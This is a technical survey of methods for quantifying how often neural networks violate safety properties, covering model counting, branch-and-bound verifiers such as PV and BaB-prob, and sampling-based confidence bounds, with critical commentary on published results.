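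Huang and colleagues present the threshold question as easier than computing the share, but in the worst case it is only slightly easier. With 100 black-and-white pixels, there are 2^100 possible inputs. Answering 101 threshold questions would give the exact number that violate the property, because each answer halves the range of possible counts.

Approximating the count is also hard if the error must be small relative to the count. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two must be zero when there are no violations and positive when there is one, so computing it would also settle the NP-complete question of whether any violation exists. Random sampling avoids this obstacle because its error is a fixed number of percentage points. It can miss a violating share of one in a billion and still be accurate to within one point.

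### NPAQ: counting the solutions of a formula

Baluta and colleagues built a tool called NPAQ for binarised networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are either -1 or 1. It translates the network and the property into one logical formula whose solutions correspond to the violating inputs, then estimates the number of solutions.

The translation begins with single neurons. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, rescales the sum with constants fixed during training, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. The bias and the rescaling constants combine into one threshold for the weighted sum. In the paper's example, a neuron with three inputs, each with weight 1, outputs 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ -0.87. If b of the inputs are 1 and the others are -1, their sum is 2b - 3, so b must be at least 1.065. Since b is a whole number, this bound can be rounded up to 2 without changing the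 output, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of its inputs are 1.

NPAQ then expresses "at least two" in logic with a sorting circuit, which moves all the ones to the front, so the condition becomes "the second sorted bit is 1". The circuit needs extra variables for its internal values, and these can make the count wrong. For example, only one setting of the inputs makes x1 and x3 both 1, but the paper's encoding leaves the first sorted bit free, so the formula has two solutions. This doesn't affect a yes-or-no verifier, because the formula still has a solution exactly when the condition can hold.

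NPAQ counts each setting of the original inputs once, whatever values the extra variables take. The count is correct if every violating input extends to at least one solution of the formula and every solution contains a violating input. Baluta and colleagues prove that both requirements hold for the individual conditions and for the whole network. The formula's size grows in proportion to the network's, and the translation took at most a minute.

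A formula can have far too many solutions to list, so NPAQ passes it to an approximate counter, ApproxMC3, which uses random hashing. The counter adds random parity conditions, each requiring the number of ones in a random subset of the input bits to be even or odd, chosen at random. On average, each condition removes half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough are left, a SAT solver (a program that finds solutions to logical formulas) lists them all. If 50 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 50 × 2 to the power 10, or 51,200. Repeating this with new conditions and taking the median makes a large error unlikely. In principle, the method can handle rare violations because the solver searches for them directly instead of relying on random inputs to find them.

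For a true count N, the guarantee is

N / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) · N, with probability at least 1 - δ.

Here ε is the tolerated relative error and 1 - δ is the confidence level. Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate then lies between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. The guarantee is loose, but the actual errors may be much smaller. On three formulas, tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the estimates by less than 10% but took about 16 times as long.

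The 84 test networks had one to three hidden layers, up to 200 neurons per layer, and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. The robustness tests used networks that classify handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. The table shows the average share of inputs misclassified when a given number of pixels change, based on 30 test images per network.

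| Neurons in hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | Timeouts at 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% | 0 of 30 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% | 4 of 30 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% | 21.17% | 38.70% | 17 of 30 |

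Baluta and colleagues conclude that the first network has the fewest misclassified inputs, but by their own figures the third has fewer at up to four pixels. The 38.70% for the largest network is hard to compare with the rest, since NPAQ finished only 13 of its 30 images. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the network trained on adversarial examples had more misclassified inputs than its ordinary version. The differences were all smaller than a factor of two. When each of two estimates may be off by a factor of 1.8, only a ratio above 3.24 guarantees which count is larger, so the stated guarantee doesn't support these rankings.

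None of the robustness results needed an approximate counter. A 100-pixel image has 5,051 versions with at most two changed pixels and about 75 million with exactly five. Running the largest network on all 75 million takes about four trillion elementary operations, which a graphics card can do in minutes. NPAQ did not finish 17 of the five-pixel regions in 24 hours.

The tool is more useful for regions too large to enumerate. Baluta and colleagues examined backdoored networks, which an attacker trains to give a chosen label to any image containing a small trigger pattern. There are 2^96 possible images with the trigger. One network gave the attacker's label to 77.70% of the test images with the trigger, but to only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Nearly all of those possible images look like random noise, and counting them equally corresponds to a uniform input distribution. Baluta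 and colleagues leave weighted counting, which would allow other distributions, to future work.

### VerQ2: following every path through a quantised network

Many small devices use several bits per value instead of one. Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2 in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. VerQ2 counts misclassified inputs in networks that use fixed-point arithmetic, and their experiments use the 8-bit format described above. It uses symbolic execution, which follows every path through a program while treating the inputs as unknowns.

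Each hidden neuron splits a path into three possible cases. If the neuron's sum is zero or less, the output is 0. If the sum reaches or exceeds 7.9375, the largest number in the format, the output is 7.9375. Otherwise the output is the sum, apart from rounding. VerQ2 adds the condition for each case to the path and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any input meets all the conditions so far. If none does, VerQ2 drops the path. At the end of a surviving path, the conditions describe the inputs that follow it through the network, and VerQ2 counts how many of them get the wrong label. The two-input example has four paths, depending on which inputs are positive. Violations occur only on the path where both are positive, which has 36 of them.

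Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of digits after the point, so the device has to round the result. VerQ2 represents each rounded result by a new integer variable, with two inequalities that force it to the correct value. The count therefore applies to the arithmetic that the device performs.

VerQ2 counts the violations on a path by having Z3 find one, adding a condition that excludes it, and running Z3 again until none remain. This takes one search per violation, so it is slow when there are many. If time runs out, the number found so far is a sound lower bound on the total, which gives a sound upper bound on robustness.

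Downing and colleagues tested 16 networks, each with at most 70 hidden neurons, that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. Each of the 160 tests covered a region in which 11 measurements could vary by up to 0.2, and VerQ2 had 30 minutes per region. It proved that 114 regions contained no violations, taking 56 seconds on average. It found the exact number of violations in five other regions and only a bound on the number in the remaining 41. By extrapolation, trying every input would have taken 22 to 25 hours per region.

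Most of the exact results were therefore counts of zero, which an ordinary verifier for quantised networks could also have established. VerQ2 finished counting the violations in only five of the 46 regions that it didn't prove fully robust. For the other 41, a sampling tool called Provero gave upper limits on robustness that were on average 5.6 percentage points lower than VerQ2's, though with 99% confidence instead of certainty. When VerQ2 does finish, its precision is hard to match. In one region of 2,951,578,112 inputs, it found exactly 374 violations, or one in 7.9 million. Exact counts can also distinguish between networks that a verifier would only report as not robust, such as two that misclassify 12 and 273 of the 1,089 inputs in the same region.

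The number of paths limits how well the method scales. With three cases per neuron, a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons each and two outputs could need 3^32 solver calls, or nearly two quadrillion. Small perturbation regions rule out most of these paths early, but larger networks and regions leave more paths to check.

### Counting in ordinary networks

Marzari and colleagues count violations in ordinary ReLU networks by treating each input as a decimal number of limited length. Their exact method splits the region repeatedly until a verifier can show that each piece contains only violations or none. It took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and with five inputs it didn't finish in 24 hours. At a resolution of 0.001, two inputs between 0 and 1 have only about a million combinations, so running the network on all of them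 would have been much faster.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, follows only one branch of the splitting. It samples some violating inputs and cuts the region at their median along one dimension, so that about half of the violations should lie on each side. It keeps one side, chosen by coin toss. After s cuts, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, and the method multiplies that count by 2^s.

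Each violation has the same chance of surviving all the coin tosses, one in 2 to the power s, wherever the cuts fall, so the scaled count is correct on average. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds the true count by a factor of 2 to the power β or more with probability at most 2 to the power -β. CountingProVe divides each result by this factor and keeps the smallest of t independent results as a lower bound. This bound is too high only if all t results are, which has probability at most 2 to the power -βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violations. Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% confidence for the resulting interval, but each bound has up to a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the calculation supports only 98.4% confidence that both are right.

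For one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, CountingProVe bounded the violating share between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Random sampling would do better here. If the true share is around 3.5%, 10,000 random inputs give a 99% confidence interval about one percentage point wide, and running a network of this size 10,000 times takes seconds. When violations are rare, CountingProVe finds few violating samples to guide its cuts, so its lower bound remains valid but can fall far below the true share.

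A count doesn't show where the violations are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) address this in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* with ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes classified as safe. It tests n random inputs from a box, accepts the box if all of them satisfy the property, and splits it if only some do. For a single accepted box, the confidence that at least a share R of it is safe is 1 - Rⁿ. For example, 459 samples give 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box is safe. An accepted box may still contain counterexamples, so it isn't part of the certified region.

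### When to count

The first step is to work out how many inputs the region contains. If there are no more than a few billion, running a small network on all of them is often practical and gives an exact answer without the risk of mistranslating the network into logic. For larger regions, NPAQ and VerQ2 are worth trying if the network is small, uses low-precision arithmetic, and may have violations too rare for sampling to find. If the share of violating inputs is likely to be several per cent and an estimate with a confidence level is acceptable, sampling takes much less computation.

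A count also applies only to the version of the network that the tool analysed. Marzari and colleagues note that violations generally don't carry over between an ordinary network and its binarised version. Even rounding the inputs can remove a violation. In the two-input example, (0.74, 0.8) gives 1.54 and violates the property, but rounding each value to the nearest half gives (0.5, 1), whose output of 1.5 is allowed. The share of violating inputs also changes. It is 4% (one of 25) if the inputs can only be multiples of one half, and 25% (one of four) if they can only be -1 or 1. These examples change only the inputs, but quantising a real network also changes its weights and intermediate results, which can move the boundary between labels in either direction. A count for the quantised version is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for the full-precision one, and the assessor should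 count violations in the version that will run.

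## Guaranteed bounds by dividing the region

Counting requires a finite set of inputs. For continuous inputs, a verifier can divide the perturbation region into pieces and try to prove that the property either holds throughout each piece or fails throughout it. Some pieces may remain undecided. The total probability of the pieces where the property is proved to hold is a guaranteed lower bound on the satisfying share. Adding the probability of the undecided pieces gives a guaranteed upper bound.

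The procedure is again branch and bound, but its goal is to measure how far the property holds, so it continues past the first counterexample, where a qualitative verifier can stop. A piece of the region that contains only violations is as useful as one that contains none.

### Quartering the two-input example

We first cut the square into four quarters and bound the output on each with interval propagation. In three quarters, at least one input is never positive, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds. In the quarter where both inputs are positive, the output ranges from 0 to 2, so the bounds don't determine how much of that quarter satisfies the property. The property therefore holds on a share of the square between 0.75 and 1.

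The second round cuts the undecided quarter into four boxes with sides of 0.5. The output is at most 1.5 in three of them. The box where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1 stays undecided and fills 0.0625 of the region.

The third round produces the first proof of violations. The output is above 1.5 where both inputs lie between 0.75 and 1, except at one corner. The property holds where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.75. The remaining two boxes have outputs between 1.25 and 1.75.

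| Round | Satisfying share at least | Satisfying share at most | Undecided part | Undecided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9531 | 0.9844 | 0.0313 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9609 | 0.9766 | 0.0156 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.9683 | 0.9692 | 0.0010 | 64 |

The true value is 0.96875. From the second round on, the undecided boxes are those crossed by the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, where violations begin. Each further round halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided boxes.

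The interval is valid after every round, so the assessor can stop as soon as the interval shows whether the network meets the requirement. The third round proves that at least 95% of inputs satisfy the property, and the fourth proves that fewer than 98% do. No round would settle a requirement of exactly 96.875%, because every interval extends to both sides of that value.

### The probability of a piece

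The probabilities of the pieces can be added because the pieces are disjoint except for shared edges, which have probability zero if the input distribution has a density. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute the sums correctly but wrongly justify the addition by calling the pieces' probabilities independent. Two disjoint pieces with positive probability are never independent, because an input that lies in one cannot lie in the other.

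Independence matters for a different step, computing the probability of a single box. If the input values vary independently, the box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its sides. For Gaussian noise, each factor is the difference between two values of the normal distribution function. When Gaussian noise is correlated, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write it as a linear function of independent variables and add that function to the front of the network as a layer. Li and colleagues instead tilt the boxes to line up with the noise.

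The proofs don't depend on the input distribution, so an assessor can reuse the same pieces for another distribution by recalculating only their weights, without running the verifier again. For example, if the noise is uniform on the positive quarter, the boxes from the fourth round put the violation probability between 9.4% and 15.6%, a range that includes the 12.5% found earlier.

Sometimes an assessor knows roughly how much probability falls in each of several large boxes, but not how it is spread inside them. Interval belief structures represent this knowledge by giving each box a range of probabilities. If the positive quarter has a probability between 20% and 30%, and nothing more is known, the satisfying share lies between 70% and 100%. Dividing the region further can't narrow that interval, because all or none of the quarter's probability might fall inside the violating triangle.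 A June 2026 proposal applies interval belief structures to neural networks, but it has no implementation yet.

### How the work grows with dimension

Halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2^n smaller boxes. The boundary between satisfying and violating inputs has one dimension fewer than the region, so it typically crosses about 2^(n-1) of them. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2 with two inputs, 16 with five and 256 with nine. With the 784 pixels of a small image, the factor is about 10^236. Making the gap ten times smaller takes about 10 times as many boxes with two inputs, 10,000 times with five and 100 million times with nine.

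Only inputs that affect the result need to count towards n. If we add 782 inputs that don't affect the result to the two-input example, a verifier that cuts only x1 and x2 still gets exactly the table above. A verifier that always cuts the longest side will cut each of the 784 inputs once before it returns to x1, because all the sides start out equal. By then it has more than 10^235 undecided boxes, compared with one after the first round of the two-input version. The rule for choosing cuts can matter more than the quality of the bounds.

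The growth is worse when violations are rare, because the upper limit on the violation probability includes the whole undecided part. The method cannot establish that the violation rate is below one in a million until the undecided part's probability is also below one in a million.

### Branch and bound with boxes

Boetius and colleagues built the tool PV around this algorithm. In each step, PV takes a batch of undecided boxes with the highest probability, since settling those would narrow the interval most. It computes output bounds for the whole batch with CROWN, adds the settled boxes to the two sums, and cuts the rest in half along one input. PV first cuts an unbounded input, such as a Gaussian one, at zero and then at points that double each time, until the outermost boxes have too little probability to matter.

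To choose which input to cut, PV computes quick interval bounds for the two halves that each possible cut would create, then picks the input that brings either half closest to a proof. Boetius and colleagues found that this rule works best in practice, but their proof that the two bounds converge on the true value doesn't cover it, because the rule might pass over some input forever. Cutting the longest side at every k-th step makes the proof apply and slows PV only slightly. The proof also assumes that there is zero probability of the output lying exactly on the property's limit. PV doesn't allow for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities, so its bounds are guaranteed only in exact arithmetic.

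PV can also handle statements that combine several probabilities. One fairness criterion requires the ratio of a network's approval rate for one group of applicants to its rate for another to be at least 0.8. If PV bounds the first rate between 0.40 and 0.44 and the second between 0.45 and 0.50, the ratio is at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so PV proves the requirement without computing either rate exactly.

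The table gives bounds on the violating share for three of the five-input ACAS Xu networks under a uniform distribution. Boetius and colleagues computed the bounds on an old desktop computer without a graphics card. The exact values come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, which its developers ran on faster hardware.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
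|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

On one of the ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe needed four hours to produce an interval about as wide as the ten-second intervals, and its interval holds only with a stated confidence level. Progress slows after the first minute, though. If the time is proportional to the number of boxes, 60 times as much time should shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.8 with five inputs. The gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for networks 4,3 and 5,8, and by a factor of 7.4 for network 4,9. After a minute, PV had not proved that network 4,9 has any violations, which a single counterexample would have shown.

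Boetius and colleagues also compared PV with ε-ProVe, the sampling-based method for finding safe boxes, which gives an upper limit at 99.9% confidence. PV's limit is certain, and in 13 of 36 cases it was also tighter and took less time to reach. In the other 23, PV took longer or gave a looser limit.

PV is fast when fewer inputs vary. On another ACAS Xu network, where only two of the five inputs varied, it took 21 seconds on average to bound the probability of one piece of steering advice. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on a similar set of problems, even though it ran on better hardware.

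A test on census data separates the effect of the number of inputs from that of network size. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and PV checks whether they treat men and women equally. With ten neurons, PV finished in under 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but took more than an hour for eight. Boetius and colleagues also kept the number of variables at four and increased the network to 10,000 neurons in one layer, which hardly changed the running time. They caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may not have had a more complicated decision boundary, so the result doesn't show that network size has little effect on running time in general.

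### Fitting the boxes to the boundary

Li and colleagues use random samples to decide where to cut. Their method takes the undecided box with the highest probability, runs the network on points inside it, tends to keep the points whose outputs are close to the limit, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree cuts the box at a value of one input so that the outputs on each side are as similar as possible, with an adjustable preference for cutting long sides, and repeats this on the smaller boxes. The paper calls the resulting boxes probabilistic hulls. CROWN then tries to prove each one safe or unsafe. An unlucky sample can lead to poor cuts and a wider interval, but it can't make the interval wrong, because a box counts toward the interval only once CROWN has proved it safe or unsafe.

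Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, which splits a set of inputs in two whenever a ReLU could be either on or off, so that the network is linear on each final piece. In the two-input example, this produces the four quarters, and within the positive quarter ProbStar can separate the violating triangle exactly. A large network has too many pieces to process, so ProbStar drops those with very low probability and leaves them undecided. It works only for ReLU networks, while Li and colleagues' method also works with other activation functions.

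The comparison covered nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian noise on the inputs. The property forbids a particular piece of advice, and the figures are probabilities that the property holds. The last column gives the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound from each pair.

| Network | Probabilistic hulls | Time | ProbStar | Time | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.9847 to 1.0000 | 47 s | 0.9337 to 0.9972 | 316 s | 0.9847 to 0.9972 |
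| 2-2 | 0.9241 to 0.9916 | 241 s | 0.8925 to 0.9804 | 430 s | 0.9241 to 0.9804 |
| 2-9 | 0.9540 to 0.9999 | 249 s | 0.8796 to 0.9997 | 747 s | 0.9540 to 0.9997 |
| 3-1 | 0.9233 to 0.9721 | 190 s | 0.9139 to 0.9695 | 274 s | 0.9233 to 0.9695 |
| 3-6 | 0.9150 to 0.9822 | 360 s | 0.8797 to 0.9792 | 577 s | 0.9150 to 0.9792 |
| 3-7 | 0.9236 to 0.9999 | 386 s | 0.9116 to 0.9977 | 465 s | 0.9236 to 0.9977 |
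| 4-1 | 0.9617 to 1.0000 | 155 s | 0.9150 to 0.9990 | 347 s | 0.9617 to 0.9990 |
| 4-7 | 0.9134 to 0.9793 | 382 s | 0.8785 to 0.9792 | 436 s | 0.9134 to 0.9792 |
| 5-3 | 0.9734 to 1.0000 | 81 s | 0.9540 to 1.0000 | 145 s | 0.9734 to 1.0000 |

The hulls gave the narrower interval on all nine networks because their lower bound on the probability that the property holds was higher. ProbStar had the better upper bound on eight, and the upper bounds tied on network 5-3. If both intervals are certain to contain the true value for the same property and input distribution, so is their overlap. For network 1-6, the hulls' interval for the violation probability includes zero, and ProbStar's extends to 6.6%. Their overlap runs from 0.28% to 1.53%. If two supposedly sound intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one of the tools has a bug.

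The new method did best on network 1-6, where its gap was 4.2 times narrower than ProbStar's. Li and colleagues had also tuned the method on that network, trying 250 combinations of settings. On the other eight networks, with the same settings, the gap was between 1.1 and 2.6 times narrower. The times above are also hard to compare because the hulls ran on a modern graphics card while ProbStar ran on the main processor.

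The stopping rule affects both the gaps and the times. The published algorithm stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen value, so the interval is no wider than that value. In the experiments, Li and colleagues instead stopped once no single undecided box had a probability above 0.00001. The bounds remain sound, but many tiny boxes can add up to a wide gap. The gap of 0.0153 on network 1-6 must come from at least 1,529 boxes, and the gap on network 3-7 from at least 7,632. The published rule is better for someone who needs an interval of a particular width, though it may take much longer.

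Li and colleagues' third competitor, labelled "BaB", failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. They cite Boetius and colleagues for it, but it always cuts the longest side, while PV uses a different rule, so we can infer little about PV from its failure. The failure is better evidence about the longest-side rule, which also did badly when it and the hull method each had 30 minutes on versions of the same networks with tanh, a smooth activation function. On network 3-6, the hull method reached a gap of 0.07 in 20 minutes, while cutting the longest side still left a gap of 0.23 after 30.

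The rocket lander benchmark uses networks with nine inputs, including the rocket's position, speed and tilt, and only 100 hidden neurons. The properties require the thrusters to counteract a tilt to the right (property 1) or to the left (property 2). On this benchmark, both tools stopped analyzing pieces with a probability below 0.001.

| Network and property | ProbStar: gap | ProbStar: time | Probabilistic hulls: gap | Probabilistic hulls: time |
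|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, property 1 | 0.72 | 141 s | 0.65 | 34 s |
| 0, property 2 | 0.83 | 225 s | 0.27 | 24 s |
| 1, property 1 | 0.55 | 225 s | 0.23 | 19 s |
| 1, property 2 | 0.36 | 117 s | 0.08 | 13 s |

The paper lists the same ProbStar time, to the millisecond, for the second and third rows, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. More importantly, a gap of 0.65 between the bounds covers almost two thirds of the range from 0 to 1. The run with hulls stopped after 34 seconds because of the relaxed rule. A longer run would have narrowed the gap, but with nine inputs each halving may take hundreds of times as many boxes.

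Most of the improvement on this benchmark came from the rule for choosing cuts. With cuts along the longest side, the average gap was 0.92, and changing how the sample points were drawn barely affected it. The new rule reduced the gap to 0.25. On ACAS Xu, however, using the new rule from the start worked much worse than cutting long sides first and switching later. On the rocket lander, switching late did not help, so a user with a new network would have to tune the method again.

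### Cutting with slanted lines

Boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly, so quartering never gives an exact answer in the two-input example. Linear bound propagation can use slanted boundaries instead. For a ReLU whose input ranges from -1 to 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The output of the two-input network is therefore at most 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, which stays within the limit of 1.5 wherever x1 + x2 is at most 1, or on 87.5% of the square. If the lower lines have slope 1, the output is at least x1 + x2, so every input with x1 + x2 above 1.5 violates the limit. Together, these bounds place the satisfying share between 0.875 and 0.96875 without dividing the square.

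PROVEN bounds probabilities in this way with one pass through the network, without cutting the region. Zhang and colleagues go further and build a description of the preimage, the set of all inputs whose outputs fall in a chosen set. For each condition on the output, linear bounds give a condition on the input that guarantees it. Together, these input conditions define a polytope, a shape with flat sides, in which every input satisfies the property. In the example, this polytope is the part of the square where x1 + x2 is at most 1.

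Zhang and colleagues choose the slopes of the lower lines to make the polytope as large as possible. Calculating its exact volume takes a lot of computing time, so their method estimates the volume from the share of random points that fall inside. Whether a point counts as inside changes abruptly at the boundary, so the method replaces this step with a smooth curve that gradient-based optimisation can use. The method then splits the region where it estimates that the polytope misses the most inputs that satisfy the property. It splits either at an input value or at a ReLU, and repeats the procedure on each part.

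The result is a set of non-overlapping polytopes that shows where the property holds as well as how often, while a probability alone shows only how often. Sampling only guides the construction, so every input in the polytopes satisfies the property. However, the lower bound on the share of inputs that satisfy it is sound only if the final volume calculation is exact rather than based on samples.

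Yang and colleagues shrink the undecided part without dividing it. Their method aims to remove spurious regions, which are sets of inputs that seem to allow violations only because the bounds are loose. In the example, the first pass leaves the inputs with x1 + x2 above 1. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be positive there, which makes both ReLUs linear. A second pass then leaves only the inputs with x1 + x2 above 1.5, which are the true violations. In larger networks, linear programming computes the new ranges. If nothing is left after several passes, the property is proved for the whole region. Otherwise, the probability of what remains is an upper bound on the violation probability.

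### Splitting on neurons

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) combines linear bounds with splits that fix whether a ReLU is on or off. In the two-input example, splitting on the first ReLU raises the lower bound from 0.875 to 0.9375. Splitting on the second gives exactly 0.96875.

A network has finitely many ReLUs, so this method eventually reaches the exact probability, whereas box cutting generally only gets closer to it. Reaching the exact value could take exponentially many cuts, but the tool can stop as soon as its bounds show whether the probability is above or below a given threshold.

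A neuron deep in the network switches along a curved or broken surface, so the verifier can't describe the two cases exactly with linear conditions on the input. Instead, it uses linear bounds on the neuron to define an inner polytope, which gives the lower bound on the probability, and an outer polytope, which gives the upper bound. Wang and Tsiotras propose two rules for choosing the next neuron. The ordered rule finishes each layer before starting the next, so the conditions it adds are always exact. The other rule picks the neuron expected to improve the output bounds most, provided that neuron's own bounds are tight enough. The ordered rule worked better on most fully connected networks, while the other rule worked better on convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer.

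Splitting on neurons produces pieces that are polytopes. A box has a simple formula for its probability, but a polytope with many sides in hundreds of dimensions does not, and Boetius and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to splitting on neurons in PV. Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities by random sampling. Their algorithm is sound if the probabilities are exact, but their published results hold only at a confidence level, which exceeded 99.99% for nearly all problems.

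The main tests checked whether a network keeps its answer with at least 95% probability under weak Gaussian noise. Each tool had 120 seconds per problem on a modern graphics card. The table shows the percentage of problems each tool settled, using the better of the two rules for BaB-prob.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN (no cuts) | PV (cuts at inputs) | BaB-prob (cuts at neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
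| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 competition benchmark | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

With five inputs, cutting boxes is clearly better. With 30 or more, splitting on neurons does better in every comparison in the table, though on the CIFAR-100 networks it settles only eight percentage points more of the problems than PROVEN does without any cuts. These percentages don't measure how tight the bounds are, since a tool can settle a 95% threshold while its bounds are still far apart. Weak noise also makes many of the problems easy.

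These appear to be the largest networks anyone has applied this kind of tool to. The CIFAR-10 network with ten hidden layers has about 12.6 million weights. Where the bounds are certain and don't just hold at a confidence level, the networks or their inputs are much smaller: 300 hidden neurons with five inputs for ACAS Xu, 100 with nine for the rocket lander, and 10,000 with only four variables for the census data. Sampling inside the undecided part can narrow such an interval further, but the result then has a confidence level too. To check the tools on toy networks, Wang and Tsiotras got the correct answers by running each network on random inputs.

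## Testing by random sampling

Running a network on random inputs can also measure the violation probability. The assessor draws n independent inputs from the input distribution, counts the number k that violate the property, and estimates the probability as k/n. This works for any network the assessor can run. The number of samples needed for a given precision does not depend on the network's size or input dimension, so sampling avoids the growth with dimension that limits box cutting. However, the result holds only at a given confidence level.

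### Confidence levels and sample sizes

In the two-input example, 1,000 random inputs contain 31 violations on average, but one run may find 25 and the next 38. A confidence level describes how reliable a procedure is despite this variation. If an assessor repeated a 95% procedure many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true violation probability. The others would miss it without looking unusual.

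The simplest way to get such an interval is Hoeffding's inequality. For a true violation probability p and any error t,

P(|k/n - p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(-2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value, and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²). Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, and halving that error takes four times as many.

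Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even when p is 50%, where the count varies most, so its interval is wider than necessary when violations are rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count. Its upper limit is the violation probability at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the one at which k or more would. If 576 of 18,445 samples violate the property, Hoeffding's interval runs from 2.1% to 4.1%, while Clopper-Pearson's runs from 2.9% to 3.4%. At this violation rate, about 1,250 samples would be enough for a Clopper-Pearson interval two percentage points wide.

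Often the assessor needs only an upper limit on the violation probability and finds no violations. The formula behind ε-ProVe's safe boxes then applies. If none of n random samples violates the property, the violation probability is below p with confidence 1 - (1 - p)ⁿ.

| Limit to show | Clean samples needed at 95% | Clean samples needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
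| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

A network passes reliably only if its true violation probability is far below the limit. If that probability is 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, 2,995 samples contain no violations only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, they contain none 74% of the time. An assessor can decide in advance to tolerate one violation, which raises the sample size to about 4,740 and the 0.05% network's chance of passing to 31%. Tolerating two raises these to about 6,300 and 39%.

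### PROVERO

If the violation probability is far from the threshold, a few samples should be enough to show which side it is on. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a tool called PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, an error margin η and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 - δ if the violation probability is at most θ, and "no" with probability at least 1 - δ if it is above θ + η, but guarantees nothing between the two values.

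A "yes" is therefore evidence only that the violation probability is at most θ + η. In one of the main settings for handwritten digits, θ was 0.01% and η was 0.1%, so this limit was 0.11%, eleven times the threshold θ.

PROVERO runs a series of tests. For each test, it picks two values and draws enough samples to tell a violation probability below the lower value from one above the higher value. A wider gap between the values needs fewer samples, so PROVERO starts with the widest gaps on either side of the threshold θ and then halves them. It stops as soon as a test shows that the violation probability is below θ or above θ + η. If no earlier test does, the last one compares θ with θ + η. Each test can give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides the allowed error probability δ among them.

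When the true probability is 30%, the threshold θ is 10% and the margin η is 0.1%, PROVERO returns "no" at 99% confidence after 4,246 samples. The paper's baseline, which uses Chernoff's inequality to estimate the probability to within half the margin, takes 55 million. An exact binomial test of fixed size would be more efficient than that baseline, but would still need about two million.

The advantage disappears for robust networks. When θ is no larger than η, as in the digit tests, the published algorithm has no early test that can return "yes", so a robust image must go through the whole series of tests. By the published formulas, that takes about 83,100 samples, close to the median of 83,121 that Baluta and colleagues report. They present their average of 80,424 as a 687-fold saving over the baseline. A single exact test would give the same two guarantees with about 10,550 samples, returning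 "yes" if at most four of them violate the property. It is therefore the better choice for networks that an assessor expects to pass.

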